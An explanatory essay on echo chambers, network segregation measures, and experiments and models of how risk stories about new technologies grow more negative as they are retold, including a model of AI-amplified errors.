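# Echo chambers, segregated networks and negative stories about new technologies

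## What are echo chambers and segregated networks?

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly share one view and mostly receive messages from each other. The idea comes from the study of American political media. In *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trace the research back to two books. Cass Sunstein's *Republic.com* (2001) is about the internet's effect on political groups, and Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's *Echo Chamber* (2008) is a study of conservative talk radio and television. Later researchers applied the term to arguments about vaccines, genetically modified (GM) crops and other technologies.

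People often hear about a new technology mostly from others who share their view of it, whether they distrust it or support it. This separation may feed negative narratives, which are stories, true or false, that present a technology as harmful or threatening. Testing whether it does requires terms for describing who hears from whom and a way to measure how far apart two groups are.

### Ties, communities and homophily

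Researchers describe who hears from whom as a network. The nodes are people or accounts, and the ties are links between them, such as friendships, follows, reposts and replies. A community is a set of nodes with many ties to each other and few to the rest of the network. A segregated network has many ties within groups and fewer cross-group ties, which join members of different groups, than it would if ties formed at random.

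Whether a network looks segregated can depend on which type of tie researchers measure. A repost usually endorses a message, while a reply may be an insult. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a study of Catalan parliamentarians on Twitter that found separate communities in their network of relations but not in their retweet network.

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. Network scientists call the resulting pattern assortative mixing, and Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, studies it for traits such as language, race and age. The pattern alone doesn't show which trait people care about. Eminente, Omodei and Starnini (2026), in *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks*, simulate a school of 60 students in which 92% of the Black students and 16% of the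 White students are women. Nobody has any racial preference, but everyone strongly prefers friends of their own gender. Cross-race friendships fall to 23% of all ties, against 49% expected by chance. Something similar could happen with a technology. If opinions on gene editing go with political party, then people who form friendships along party lines will also be separated by their views on gene editing, even if no one chose a friend for those views.

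A network can be segregated without containing echo chambers. In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measure echo chambers by the correlation between each person's opinion and the average opinion of the people who influence them. They compare two networks made of the same two tight clusters. In one, both opinions occur throughout both clusters, so people hear both views even though few links connect the clusters. In the other, each cluster has its own opinion, and the correlation appears only in this network.

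A platform where nearly everybody agrees can also be an echo chamber, but a measure of segregation would miss it because the data contain no second group. *Bounded Confidence* (Weber, Atran and Davis, 2022) reports work by Cinelli and colleagues in which Reddit users formed a single, moderately liberal cluster and users of Gab, a smaller social network, formed a single, strongly conservative one.

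### Filter bubbles and epistemic bubbles

Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the separation that algorithms create when a search engine or feed learns what a user likes and shows more of it. The size of this effect is in doubt. Weber and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Bakshy and colleagues that compared what users' friends shared with what the users saw. Conservatives saw about 5% less material from the other side than their friends had shared, and liberals about 8% less. Users also engaged much less with the opposing material they did see, so their own choices may have caused much of the narrowing.

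The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, makes a different distinction. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident. Someone who gets the news from friends chosen for their sense of humor will miss whatever those friends miss. Filter bubbles are epistemic bubbles produced by technology. An echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, is a group whose members trust each other heavily and outsiders hardly at all, and the beliefs a person must share to belong include reasons for distrusting outsiders. Such a group can exist even where information flows well, because members may read the opposing press regularly and discount all of it.

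Nguyen argues that exposure to missing facts can burst an epistemic bubble, but may have no effect on an echo chamber or may strengthen it. An echo chamber's leaders can tell members in advance what outsiders will say, so when an outsider says it, the leaders look more reliable. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking at a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Users of the online forum where the theory had grown then decided that he was a paid actor. Nguyen supports the argument with cases, but does not establish how often exposure backfires in practice.

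Nguyen's definition is narrower than the plain one, which requires only shared views and messages from inside the group. Most of the evidence fits the plain definition. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 quantitative studies of echo chambers on social media and found that they hardly reflected Nguyen's conception. Most researchers had analysed ties and posts. Such evidence can show that GM opponents mostly hear from other GM opponents, but not whether they would believe a plant scientist who joined the conversation.

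Even with the plainer definition, studies disagree. Of the 129 studies, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in method. Studies of homophily in platform data tended to find echo chambers, while surveys of people's whole media diet tended not to. Both could be right, since a person whose reposts are entirely one-sided may still watch the evening news. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that journals may favour positive results, so the share of studies that found echo chambers is a poor guide to how common they are.

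### How to measure segregation

A network might have equal numbers of supporters and opponents of GM crops, with 100 ties among them. If 90 ties are internal, joining two people in the same group, and ten are cross-group, the internal share is 90%. If people formed ties without regard to group, the expected internal share would be 50%, because half of each person's contacts would come from their own side.

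Modularity is the gap between those two figures. Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan defined it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* as

$$Q = \sum_i (e_{ii} - a_i^2)$$

where $e_{ii}$ is the share of all ties that lie inside group $i$, and $a_i$ is the share of all tie ends that belong to its members. In the example each group holds 45 of the internal ties and half of the tie ends, so $Q = 2 \times (0.45 - 0.25) = 0.4$, which is the same as 0.9 − 0.5. Zero means no more internal ties than chance would give. With two equal groups the maximum is 0.5, so 0.4 is high. Newman and Girvan obtained about the same value for a university karate club in the 1970s, from friendships recorded before a quarrel over fees broke the club in two. Their method, working from the friendships alone, put all but one member at most on the side that the member later joined.

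David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced the E-I index in 1988. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter, gives the formula as external ties minus internal ties, divided by total ties. With 10 external and 90 internal ties, the index is (10 − 90)/100 = −0.8. It runs from −1, where every tie is internal, to 1, where every tie crosses between groups. It does not compare the ties with what would be expected by chance.

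Now suppose that supporters are 80% of the population and opponents 20%. If everyone has equally many ties and forms them at random, the internal share is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Chance alone makes 68% of ties internal. The same 90 internal ties out of 100 then mean something rather different:

| | Equal groups | 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
| Internal share observed | 90% | 90% |
| Internal share expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
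| Modularity | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| E-I index | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| E-I index expected by chance | 0 | −0.36 |
| Coleman index | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The E-I index stays the same, although the value expected by chance has dropped from 0 to −0.36. For this reason, *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) uses a modified version that allows for groups of unequal size. The Coleman index, which Eminente and colleagues use, handles the problem by dividing the excess of internal ties over chance by the largest possible excess, so 1 always means complete segregation.

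Group size matters for any comparison between sceptics and enthusiasts. Under random mixing, members of the 80% side would have 80% of their ties with people who agree with them, and members of the 20% side only 20%. Judged by these raw shares, the majority would look like an echo chamber and the minority would look open, even though both groups pick their contacts in the same way. The 68% figure is also a simplification, because some people have far more ties than others. Eminente and colleagues show that in a homophilic network with a 20% minority, ignoring this can give an index of 0.67 where the correct value is 0.60.

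A worse problem arises when researchers don't know who belongs to which group and let software find the groups. An algorithm that looks for the two halves with the fewest ties between them will find two halves in almost any network. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight measures, including modularity and the E-I index, on 203 Twitter networks. It compared each network with randomly shuffled copies, some of which kept each account's number of ties but changed whom the ties connected. One of the measures is how often a random walk along the ties stays on the side where it began. On that measure, a network about a British election debate scored 0.57 and its shuffled copies averaged 0.27, so about half the score did not depend on who was talking to whom. A network from a Finnish election scored 0.68, lower than its shuffled copies, which scored 0.74.

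This problem is worst in sparse networks, and the Twitter networks averaged about three ties per account. Salloum and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the average score of the shuffled networks from the real network's score. This correction made all eight measures better at identifying the networks whose tweets human readers had judged to be polarised. Without such a baseline, a score is weak evidence of polarisation. The measures also assume that every tie is friendly, which is false for replies in a quarrel. One way to avoid this assumption is to use a signed network, which marks each tie as friendly or hostile.

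### Three separate claims

The worry about closed groups and new technologies runs together three claims that need different evidence.

- **Stories grow more negative in retelling.** This concerns what people keep, drop and add when they pass a message on. Psychologists test it with a diffusion chain, an experiment in which each participant passes a message to the next, as in the game of telephone.
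- **Segregation sustains or intensifies negative stories.** This concerns the shape of the network. Theorists have proposed several mechanisms, among them biased assimilation (giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes) and complex contagion (spread that needs several contacts to pass something on before a person adopts it).
- **Cross-group exposure reduces polarisation.** Cross-group exposure means seeing or hearing the views of people from the other group, in a feed or in conversation.

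Amplification, the usual name for what an echo chamber does to a story, can mean an increase in the story's reach, duration or negativity. One can increase without the others. For example, a repost button copies a story word for word, so a group can keep a story circulating for years without making it more negative.

The word "polarisation" is just as ambiguous. Opinion polarisation means that groups' beliefs about an issue move further apart. Affective polarisation means that groups grow to dislike each other, whatever their opinions, and survey researchers often measure it by asking people to rate their feelings towards a group from 0 to 100. Two people who discuss gene editing could come to like each other more while disagreeing as much as before. Salloum and colleagues use the word for the separation of communities in a network, which is closer to segregation.

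Each claim could be true without the others. People might drop the reassuring details whenever they retell a story, in mixed crowds as much as in closed groups, because they find those details dull. Segregation might keep a story circulating among people who repeat it exactly. Cross-group exposure might calm a dispute that had some other cause but fail to calm one that segregation caused, because if Nguyen is right about distrust, new ties between the groups may come too late to help.

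Negative stories about a technology can be true, as the warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol were. A story that grows darker in retelling can become more accurate if the first version played down a real danger. Distrust of outsiders can also be justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been wise to believe that most people around them were corrupt and untrustworthy.

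Enthusiasts can form echo chambers just as sceptics can. Nguyen's possible examples include anti-vaccination groups, CrossFit, particular diets and some academic subdisciplines. In one of Nguyen's examples, a person who believes in the paleo diet chooses peers to trust because they share this belief, then treats their agreement as further evidence for the diet. Investors who admire the same biotechnology company could make the same mistake.

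Weber and colleagues describe studies of Facebook in which users counted as polarised if at least 95% of their activity went to one type of page, either science or conspiracy. By this measure, 91.5% of users who had interacted with a conspiracy page were polarised towards conspiracy, and 76.8% of those who had interacted with a science page were polarised towards science. The science readers were only somewhat less polarised, and reading science pages is at best a rough proxy for enthusiasm about any particular technology.

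## Why do stories about a technology turn more negative as they are retold?

Research on why stories become more negative as they are retold usually starts from the social amplification of risk framework. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public alarm. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radioactivity that escaped was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules, more public opposition and less use of reactors around the world.

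### Amplification stations

The framework treats news of a hazard as a signal that passes through a series of "amplification stations" on its way to the public. A station can be a scientist who assesses the risk, a government agency, a newspaper, a campaign group, a circle of friends or anyone else who repeats the news. Each one strengthens some parts of the signal, weakens others, and may add or drop parts.

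This filtering can start very early. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was under public pressure over food and groundwater, so it concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the fumigant ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Politicians and journalists therefore heard from the start about tainted food and water, but not about exposure through the air from petrol.

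Amplification happens in two stages. In the first, information spreads. Kasperson and colleagues expected four features of that information to affect public concern: volume, open dispute over the facts, dramatic presentation, and words that call up strong images, such as "dump" for a waste site. In the second stage, people interpret the news using rules of thumb and the values they already hold, political groups take sides over it, and a place or technology can acquire a lasting stigma.

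People also respond to what they think an event is a sign of. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little wider concern, because trains are familiar. But people may take a small accident in a genetic engineering laboratory as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. Their response then has its own effects, which can lead to further responses. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%.

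The framework also predicts that stations can play a hazard down. Kasperson and colleagues listed indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that drew little public interest in the 1980s. They took the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening. Below, "amplification" means that a story becomes more negative, unless otherwise noted.

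The framework is hard to test because it allows for both outcomes, so almost any public reaction fits it. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as a first step towards a theory and left open whether such a theory could ever predict which hazards would alarm people. They made a more definite prediction about personal networks. Friends check their views against each other and tend to share a bias, so different circles should end up with different levels of concern. This could happen even if the public as a whole grew no more alarmed.

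### The triclosan chains

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, tested what happens when people pass a risk story along by word of mouth, using the example of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical in soap. In April 2013 they ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six articles from the first page of Google results for "Triclosan", then discussed the subject with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person talked to the third, and so on.

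Most of the content disappeared quickly. The researchers identified 61 separate pieces of information across all the conversations. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them, 13 reached the next conversation and 3 reached the last, all in distorted form. Later speakers added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. The messages in different chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's at the first position, and 87% at the tenth. The last conversation in one chain was about Greenpeace protests, in another about breastfeeding and in a third about damage to the environment.

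Coders then marked each sentence as positive (triclosan is safe or well controlled), negative (it is harmful) or neutral. Both positive and negative statements became rarer along the chains, but positive ones declined faster. According to the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the counts, the tenth speaker made about 24% as many negative statements as the first, but only 11% as many positive ones. At those rates, a message that started evenly balanced would be about 69% negative by the tenth speaker.

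To see who was responsible, the researchers gave each participant two filtering coefficients:

$$k^-_p = \frac{n^-_p}{n^-_{p-1}}, \qquad k^+_p = \frac{n^+_p}{n^+_{p-1}}$$

Here $n^-_p$ and $n^+_p$ are the numbers of negative and positive statements made by the speaker at position $p$. Someone who hears ten negative and ten positive statements and passes on eight negative and five positive ones has a negative coefficient of 0.8 and a positive coefficient of 0.5. The negative coefficient was higher on average and for most individuals. Some people passed on a larger share of the positive statements, which made the message more reassuring.

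Personal opinion explained part of the difference. People who rated triclosan as more dangerous made their messages more negative, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Because they gave the rating after their conversations, a frightening message could have produced both the higher rating and the added negativity. A later experiment supports the idea that opinion comes first. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) measured concern before people read anything and found a similar correlation (0.29) with the negativity of what they then wrote.

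Popovic and colleagues used the same six articles, and their coding shows that 81% of the articles' non-neutral statements about triclosan were negative. The story was therefore already negative at the start of the chains, and retelling removed much of the little reassurance it contained.

### How a listener's opinion changes

Moussaïd and colleagues also measured how far each message moved the person who heard it. They summarised the effect in an update rule:

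$$a = a_0 + s\,(m - a_0)$$

Here $a_0$ is the listener's perceived risk before hearing the message, from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous), and $a$ is the perceived risk afterwards. The message's negative share, $m$, is the fraction of its positive and negative statements that are negative. The influence factor $s$ is how far the listener moves towards the message, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The experiment gave a value of about 0.45 for $s$. A listener who starts at 0.5 and hears a message that is 75% negative moves to 0.5 + 0.45 × (0.75 − 0.5), or about 0.61.

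The rule leaves out part of the line that the researchers fitted, which had a slope of 0.45 and a constant of −0.14. With the constant included, the same listener ends up at about 0.47, slightly less worried than before. The constant may come from differences between the questionnaires. Nobody knew much about triclosan in advance, so the first questionnaire asked about chemicals in food safety and cosmetics generally, and the second asked about triclosan itself. The two scales also may not match, because a message with 75% negative sentences doesn't necessarily describe a danger of 0.75. The slope is better evidence than the exact predictions. People who heard a message more negative than their own view tended to end up more worried than people who heard a milder one.

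Popovic and colleagues estimated the influence factor at 0.43 for their control group by assuming the rule and solving it for $s$ with the group's averages. The result is close to the earlier estimate, but it doesn't test whether the rule has the right form. Their main finding was that the factor varies. It was only 0.23 among people who had just completed a stressful task of public speaking and mental arithmetic.

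### Why like-minded chains amplify more

In the experiment worried and relaxed people sat in the same chains, and their influences partly cancelled. Moussaïd and colleagues used simulations to see what would happen without this mixing. Each simulated person hears a message, updates by the rule above and passes on a slightly altered version. The more worried the speaker is, the more likely the speaker is to add a negative statement and drop a positive one. (The preprint prints these probabilities the wrong way round, so that worried speakers would add reassurance. That would contradict both the experiment and the simulation results.)

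A rough calculation shows the mechanism. Start with ten positive and ten negative statements, set the influence factor at 0.5 as in the main simulations, and follow the average change while ignoring chance:

| Everyone's perceived risk at the start | Negative share at the start | After ten retellings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 69% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 in turn | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 31% |

In the first chain, a listener at 0.8 hears the balanced message and moves to 0.65. This listener is calmer but still on the worried side of 0.5, and so retells the message a little more negatively. The next listener gets less reassurance and changes the message a little more. After about 20 retellings, no positive statements remain, and each new listener moves from 0.8 to 0.9. Listening to its own members has made a moderately worried group very worried. The calm group shifts in the opposite direction,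 and its members end up at 0.1. In the mixed chain, each speaker reverses most of the previous speaker's changes to the message.

The starting message matters little in this model. In a group at 0.8, any message that starts out more than 20% negative will on average end up entirely negative. In the simulations, even a neutral message in a neutral group could drift to either extreme, because a few chance changes were enough to start the drift.

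The model contains no general preference for bad news, yet it reproduced the rising negativity of the real chains because the real participants were already somewhat worried about chemicals, with an average of 0.65. The triclosan experiment therefore doesn't show whether stories become more negative because people prefer bad news or because retelling moves a story towards what the group already believes. If the second explanation is the whole one, a story retold among people who like a technology should become more positive, because they would drop the warnings just as sceptics drop the reassurance.

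So far, the link between retelling and echo chambers rests on simulation. Moussaïd and colleagues did not group their participants by opinion, so they did not test chains of like-minded people.

### Nuclear energy and food additives

Stories about some hazards may become more negative in retelling than stories about others. Psychologists call dangers that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, such as nuclear accidents and terrorism, "dread risks". Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared nuclear energy, a high-dread topic, with food additives, a low-dread one. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, and arranged them in 14 chains, seven for each topic. The participants wrote messages online.

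This time, the first person in each chain read a balanced set of four documents on the topic, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements in total. Even so, 74% of the evaluative statements in the nuclear messages and 65% of those in the food messages were negative. Negativity rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food ones. The 65% average means that writers still made the food story more negative than the documents were, perhaps as early as the first message.

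Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread makes negativity rise faster, but their test comparing the slopes of the two topics found no significant difference (p = 0.62). A significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another don't show that the two rises differ, especially with only seven chains in each. The difference in the overall level of negativity is better supported, but dread may not be the reason. The two topics differ in many other ways, as Jagiello and Hills acknowledge. The nuclear documents described Chernobyl, a forest that turned red and died, and children in Fukushima with lumps on their thyroids. The tests also count the 154 messages as independent observations, although each message depends on the one before it, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

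The negativity of the message a writer had received best predicted how negative the writer's own message would be. The writer's initial worry had a smaller effect. People who said they knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages, and what they read changed their opinions less. Knowledge may explain this, but people who had read up on nuclear power before the experiment probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

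Each chain split into two branches at the sixth person to test whether the original documents would correct the message. Both sixth people received the fifth person's message, but only one also received the documents. Seeing the documents made people much more accurate, with 20% of statements distorted on the informed branch and 61% on the uninformed one. The informed messages also contained more new statements. In the nuclear chains, though, the informed messages were still more negative than those at the start of the chain, and their negativity did not differ detectably from that of the uninformed messages (p = 0.157).

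That comparison involved only seven messages on each side, so it could easily have missed a useful reduction in negativity. The result therefore doesn't show that balanced information has no effect on tone. It does show that a person can have the facts in front of them, report them correctly, and still choose mostly the bad ones. Jagiello and Hills suggest that the sixth person learned what to look for from the fifth person's message. Corrections outside the laboratory raise further problems, such as whether anyone reads them.

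The University of Warwick's press release for the study, *Bad news becomes hysteria in crowds, new research shows*, reported that stories about dreaded topics grew more negative "in every chain" and that the facts had failed to calm the "hysteria". The paper reports averages across chains, and the study did not measure hysteria. The release also left out the two most reassuring findings, the result for food additives and the large drop in distortion.

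### Does the effect replicate?

Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim found the same broad pattern in a much larger study, using data from about 11,000 participants. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, people further from the original source tended to select facts, add their own interpretations and lean towards the negative. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) also describes factual detail declining as opinion grows. This research concerned news stories in general, which suggests that the negative tilt isn't limited to stories about frightening technologies.

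Popovic and colleagues found a different result when the story was retold only once. Each participant read the triclosan articles and wrote a message for somebody else. In the unstressed group, 43% of statements were negative, 13% were positive and the rest were neutral. Excluding neutral statements, about 77% were negative, slightly less than in the articles. Writers had mainly dropped neutral material, so their messages were more opinionated but not more one-sided. These participants also began with low concern, about 0.26 on the same 0-to-1 scale. If people pull a story towards what they already believe, those with little concern should not make alarming articles more alarming, and these participants didn't. However, one written retelling is a weak test, and the effect may only appear after several retellings.

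Stronger counter-evidence comes from experiments in which people had to decide whether to warn each other at all. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (2020) describes a game in which connected players could send "safe" or "danger" signals before a disaster that might or might not strike. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false and the warnings were true. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a later version with several rounds. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but fewer in later rounds. Experience seems to have made players more willing to act on a warning.

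These games show that alarming messages don't automatically have an advantage. They don't directly contradict the chains, because players sent one of two fixed signals and had no story to trim or reword. People asked to talk about triclosan may dwell on the harms, while people free to say nothing, or to say that all is well, may do that instead.

Evidence on AI is thinner, and the main recent experiment did not use a chain. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance of generative AI* (2026) tested reactions to AI in health consultations. Coverage that stressed the risks led to higher perceived risk than coverage that stressed the benefits. The effect was large, accounting for about a fifth of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. A consultation that went better than expected lowered perceived risk, but by less. This fits the framework's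 first stage, in which a news outlet acts as a station, but it doesn't show what readers would have told their friends.

### From chains to real networks

Participants in a laboratory chain can't check a story, ask a second person about it or decide not to repeat it, as people usually can outside the laboratory. Each of these choices could change the result. A second source might restore a detail that the first one dropped. But if only the most worried people repeat a story, the real chain will consist of worried people even when most of the population is calm. The experiments exclude this kind of selection because every participant has to pass the story on.

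The triclosan participants talked from memory, which is a good model of a conversation at work but a poor model of reposting on social media. Online, stories might become more negative mainly through the comments people add or through their choice of which stories to repost. A link to the original article also gives every reader the chance to read it, which only the informed branch had in the nuclear chains.

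The subject may also matter. Triclosan was new to nearly everyone, so participants had only general worries about chemicals to draw on, whereas people who argue about GM crops or vaccines have held their opinions for years. The simulations suggest that firm opinions would move a message further towards the teller's view, but such people may also know more, and in the nuclear and food chains the more knowledgeable participants passed on less negativity. The chains give good reason to expect that a story loses detail and moves towards its tellers' opinions. They are a much weaker basis for predicting how negative a story will become in a network where people have many ties and hear it from several sides, which is a question for the network models.

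### Is it reasonable to pass on warnings first?

Triclosan shows that a more negative story is not necessarily a worse one. When an earlier study reported that triclosan impaired muscle function, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, said that the effects depended on concentrations far above those shown to be harmless. The expert added that nobody had identified a risk to humans but that scientists should stay alert. Someone who has time to repeat only half of this must choose between "no known risk" and "stay alert". In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration effectively banned triclosan in household soap. Westfall, Flores-Mireles and colleagues (2019) note in *The widely used antimicrobial triclosan induces high levels of antibiotic tolerance* that Canada and Australia had not done the same. The ban doesn't make the garbled claims at the end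 of each chain true, but participants left wary of triclosan were closer to the later American policy than those left reassured.

It can also make sense to pass on a warning that is probably false. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a soap ingredient causes harm worth £100 to avoid, and that switching soap costs £2. A listener who switches pays £2 to avoid £10 of harm on average, even though nine in ten such warnings are false alarms. Reassurance could save the listener £2 at most. *Collective communication and behaviour* describes the two possible errors as a false alert that causes needless confusion and a delay when people ought to leave. When the second error is much worse than the first, a sensible speaker with little time will mention the danger and leave out the rest.

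If every speaker puts warnings first, the share of negative statements that reaches people further down the chain reflects this habit as well as the danger. A careful listener would allow for this, but the update rule describes one who doesn't, and who treats a message that is 90% negative as evidence of a danger close to 0.9. Participants in the nuclear and food chains did become more worried, by 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, after material that had begun with as many good points as bad. Some of that increase could be ordinary learning about risks they hadn't considered, so it isn't clear how far they failed to allow for the speakers' habit.

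The case for warning first also depends on the precaution doing little harm. Switching soap is harmless enough, but refusing a vaccine can be fatal, so a false warning about a vaccine may do more harm than a false reassurance. Precautions can also create new dangers. Kasperson and colleagues note that after Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation.

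## What does segregation do to a story in theory?

The predicted effect of segregation on a story depends heavily on what we assume about how people combine what they hear from several contacts, who may disagree. Under different assumptions, segregation can make a negative view last longer without making it more negative, drive sceptics and supporters to opposite extremes, or even help a story reach people outside the group where it began.

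### When people average what they hear

The simplest assumption is that people average each other's opinions, as in a model the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Each person holds an opinion between 0 and 1, which here represents how dangerous a technology seems to them. In every round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them.

Suppose that sceptics and supporters form two equal groups with average opinions $A$ and $B$. Everyone gives weight $p$ to their own group's average and $1-p$ to the other's. After one round the averages are

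$$A' = pA + (1-p)B, \qquad B' = pB + (1-p)A$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $A' - B' = (2p-1)(A - B)$, so the gap shrinks by a factor of $2p-1$ every round. Adding them gives $A' + B' = A + B$, so the overall average never moves. With $p = 0.9$, sceptics who start at 0.8 and supporters who start at 0.2 move to 0.74 and 0.26. The half-life of the gap is $\ln 0.5 / \ln(2p-1)$ rounds:

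| Weight on own group | Share of the gap left after one round | Half-life in rounds | Sceptics' opinion after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 3 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 34 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 99.8% | 346 | 0.79 |

When groups are already quite closed, closing a little more can therefore make their disagreement last much longer. But segregation only preserves the negative view here. A mildly worried sceptic may become more worried, moving towards the group's average, but nobody becomes more worried than the most worried person was at the start.

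*How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2012) extends this result to any number of groups of any size. When the groups are equal in size, its measure of homophily is the Coleman index, which is $2p-1$ for two groups. The earlier example of 90 internal and 10 cross-group ties had an index of 0.80, so its gap would shrink to 80% of its previous size each round. The paper also shows that a large population needs roughly $\log n / \log(1/h)$ rounds to reach close agreement, where $n$ is the number of people and $h$ is the homophily measure. For a million people, this gives about 62 rounds at $h = 0.8$ and 680 at $h = 0.98$, and the true figure should be within a factor of two.

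The number of ties per person hardly affects how quickly people come to agree. If everyone doubles their contacts but keeps the same proportion in each group, each group has the same influence as before. But when people believe and repeat a rumour on first hearing, its speed depends on how many ties they have, and very little on homophily. So everyone in a well-connected but segregated population could hear a rumour within days and still take years to agree on whether it is true.

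Golub and Jackson give an example of how long factual disagreements can last. In an October 2004 poll, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Sixteen months later, the figures were 41% and 7%. Averaging could explain why the gap closed so slowly, but not why both figures fell, since it would have raised the Democrats' figure. News reports, or something else outside the two groups, were probably changing people's minds as well.

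Slow averaging is a problem when the minority has the better information. Golub and Jackson study a population that must vote on a policy when most of the evidence for the right choice is in the smaller group. For example, a population might vote on banning a chemical that is dangerous. In the minority, which makes up 40% of the population, 80% of people have seen evidence of the danger, compared with 45% in the majority. An immediate vote would ban the chemical, with 59% in favour. But if each group first talks mostly to itself, everyone in the majority settles on a belief near 0.45 and votes against the ban, which loses by 60 to 40. Everybody approaches 0.59 and votes for the ban only after enough talk across the groups. Segregation delays a true warning here, and it could delay a true reassurance in the same way.

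Averaging has some experimental support. Golub and Jackson cite a study in which averaging described how people updated their views better than more sophisticated rules did. But another experiment they cite suggests that people can avoid counting the same information twice when they know where each piece came from. The model also doesn't show how long a negative view would last in practice, because a round has no fixed length and could be one conversation or a year.

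Pure averaging ends in agreement, which seems too optimistic for a debate as old as the one over GM crops. In a common variant, which Starnini and colleagues describe, people keep some weight on the opinion they started with. The gap then never closes completely, though it still can't exceed its original size. If that weight is 20%, the two groups end up with 20% of their original gap when they mix freely, 56% when $p = 0.9$ and 93% when $p = 0.99$.

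### When errors grow as they circulate

Averaging cannot make a whole population's errors grow, but other processes can. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models false information that people pass to each other while AI systems both supply information and retrain on what people circulate. In each round, the model multiplies the errors by an amplification parameter, $\alpha$, which represents resharing and ranking algorithms. "Amplification" here means that people's beliefs move further from the truth, in either direction.

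People also check or forget a share $\delta$ of the errors in each round and take a share $\mu$ of their information from AI. If the AI's own errors are constant, the population's errors stay bounded as long as $\alpha(1-\delta)(1-\mu)$ is below 1. With $\alpha = 1.3$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\mu = 0.1$, the product is 0.936. Retraining adds a feedback term of $(1-\delta)\mu$, or 0.08, which brings the total to 1.016. Errors then grow without limit unless someone filters out at least a fifth of the AI's errors before they reach people.

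Homophily does not appear in this condition. It makes differences between groups fade more slowly but doesn't raise $\alpha$. In the example, the difference between two equal groups falls to 75% of its size each round when $p = 0.9$ and to 92% when $p = 0.99$. As in plain averaging, segregation makes a distortion last longer in one place, but something else has to make it grow.

Bos and Bosi go further and argue that segregated populations need stricter filtering over any limited period, because errors that linger in one group keep returning to the AI's training data. That doesn't follow when the groups are equal in size and influence. The AI in their model learns from the average error, and segregation between equal groups doesn't change that average in any round. If one group had more influence than the other, segregation could raise or lower the average.

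### When people favour evidence that fits

To get opinions that become more extreme, theorists usually change how people treat disagreement. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, prove that averaging never increases the total disagreement across a network's ties, even when homophily is very strong. They then add biased assimilation, with the update rule

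$$x' = \frac{x^b s}{x^b s + (1-x)^b (1-s)}$$

Here $x$ is a person's opinion, $s$ is the average opinion of that person's contacts, and $b$ is the strength of the bias. (The full rule also lets people weight their own previous opinion.) When $b = 0$, the rule is plain averaging. When $b = 1$, a sceptic at 0.7 gives a weight of 0.7 to what contacts say about harm and 0.3 to what they say about safety.

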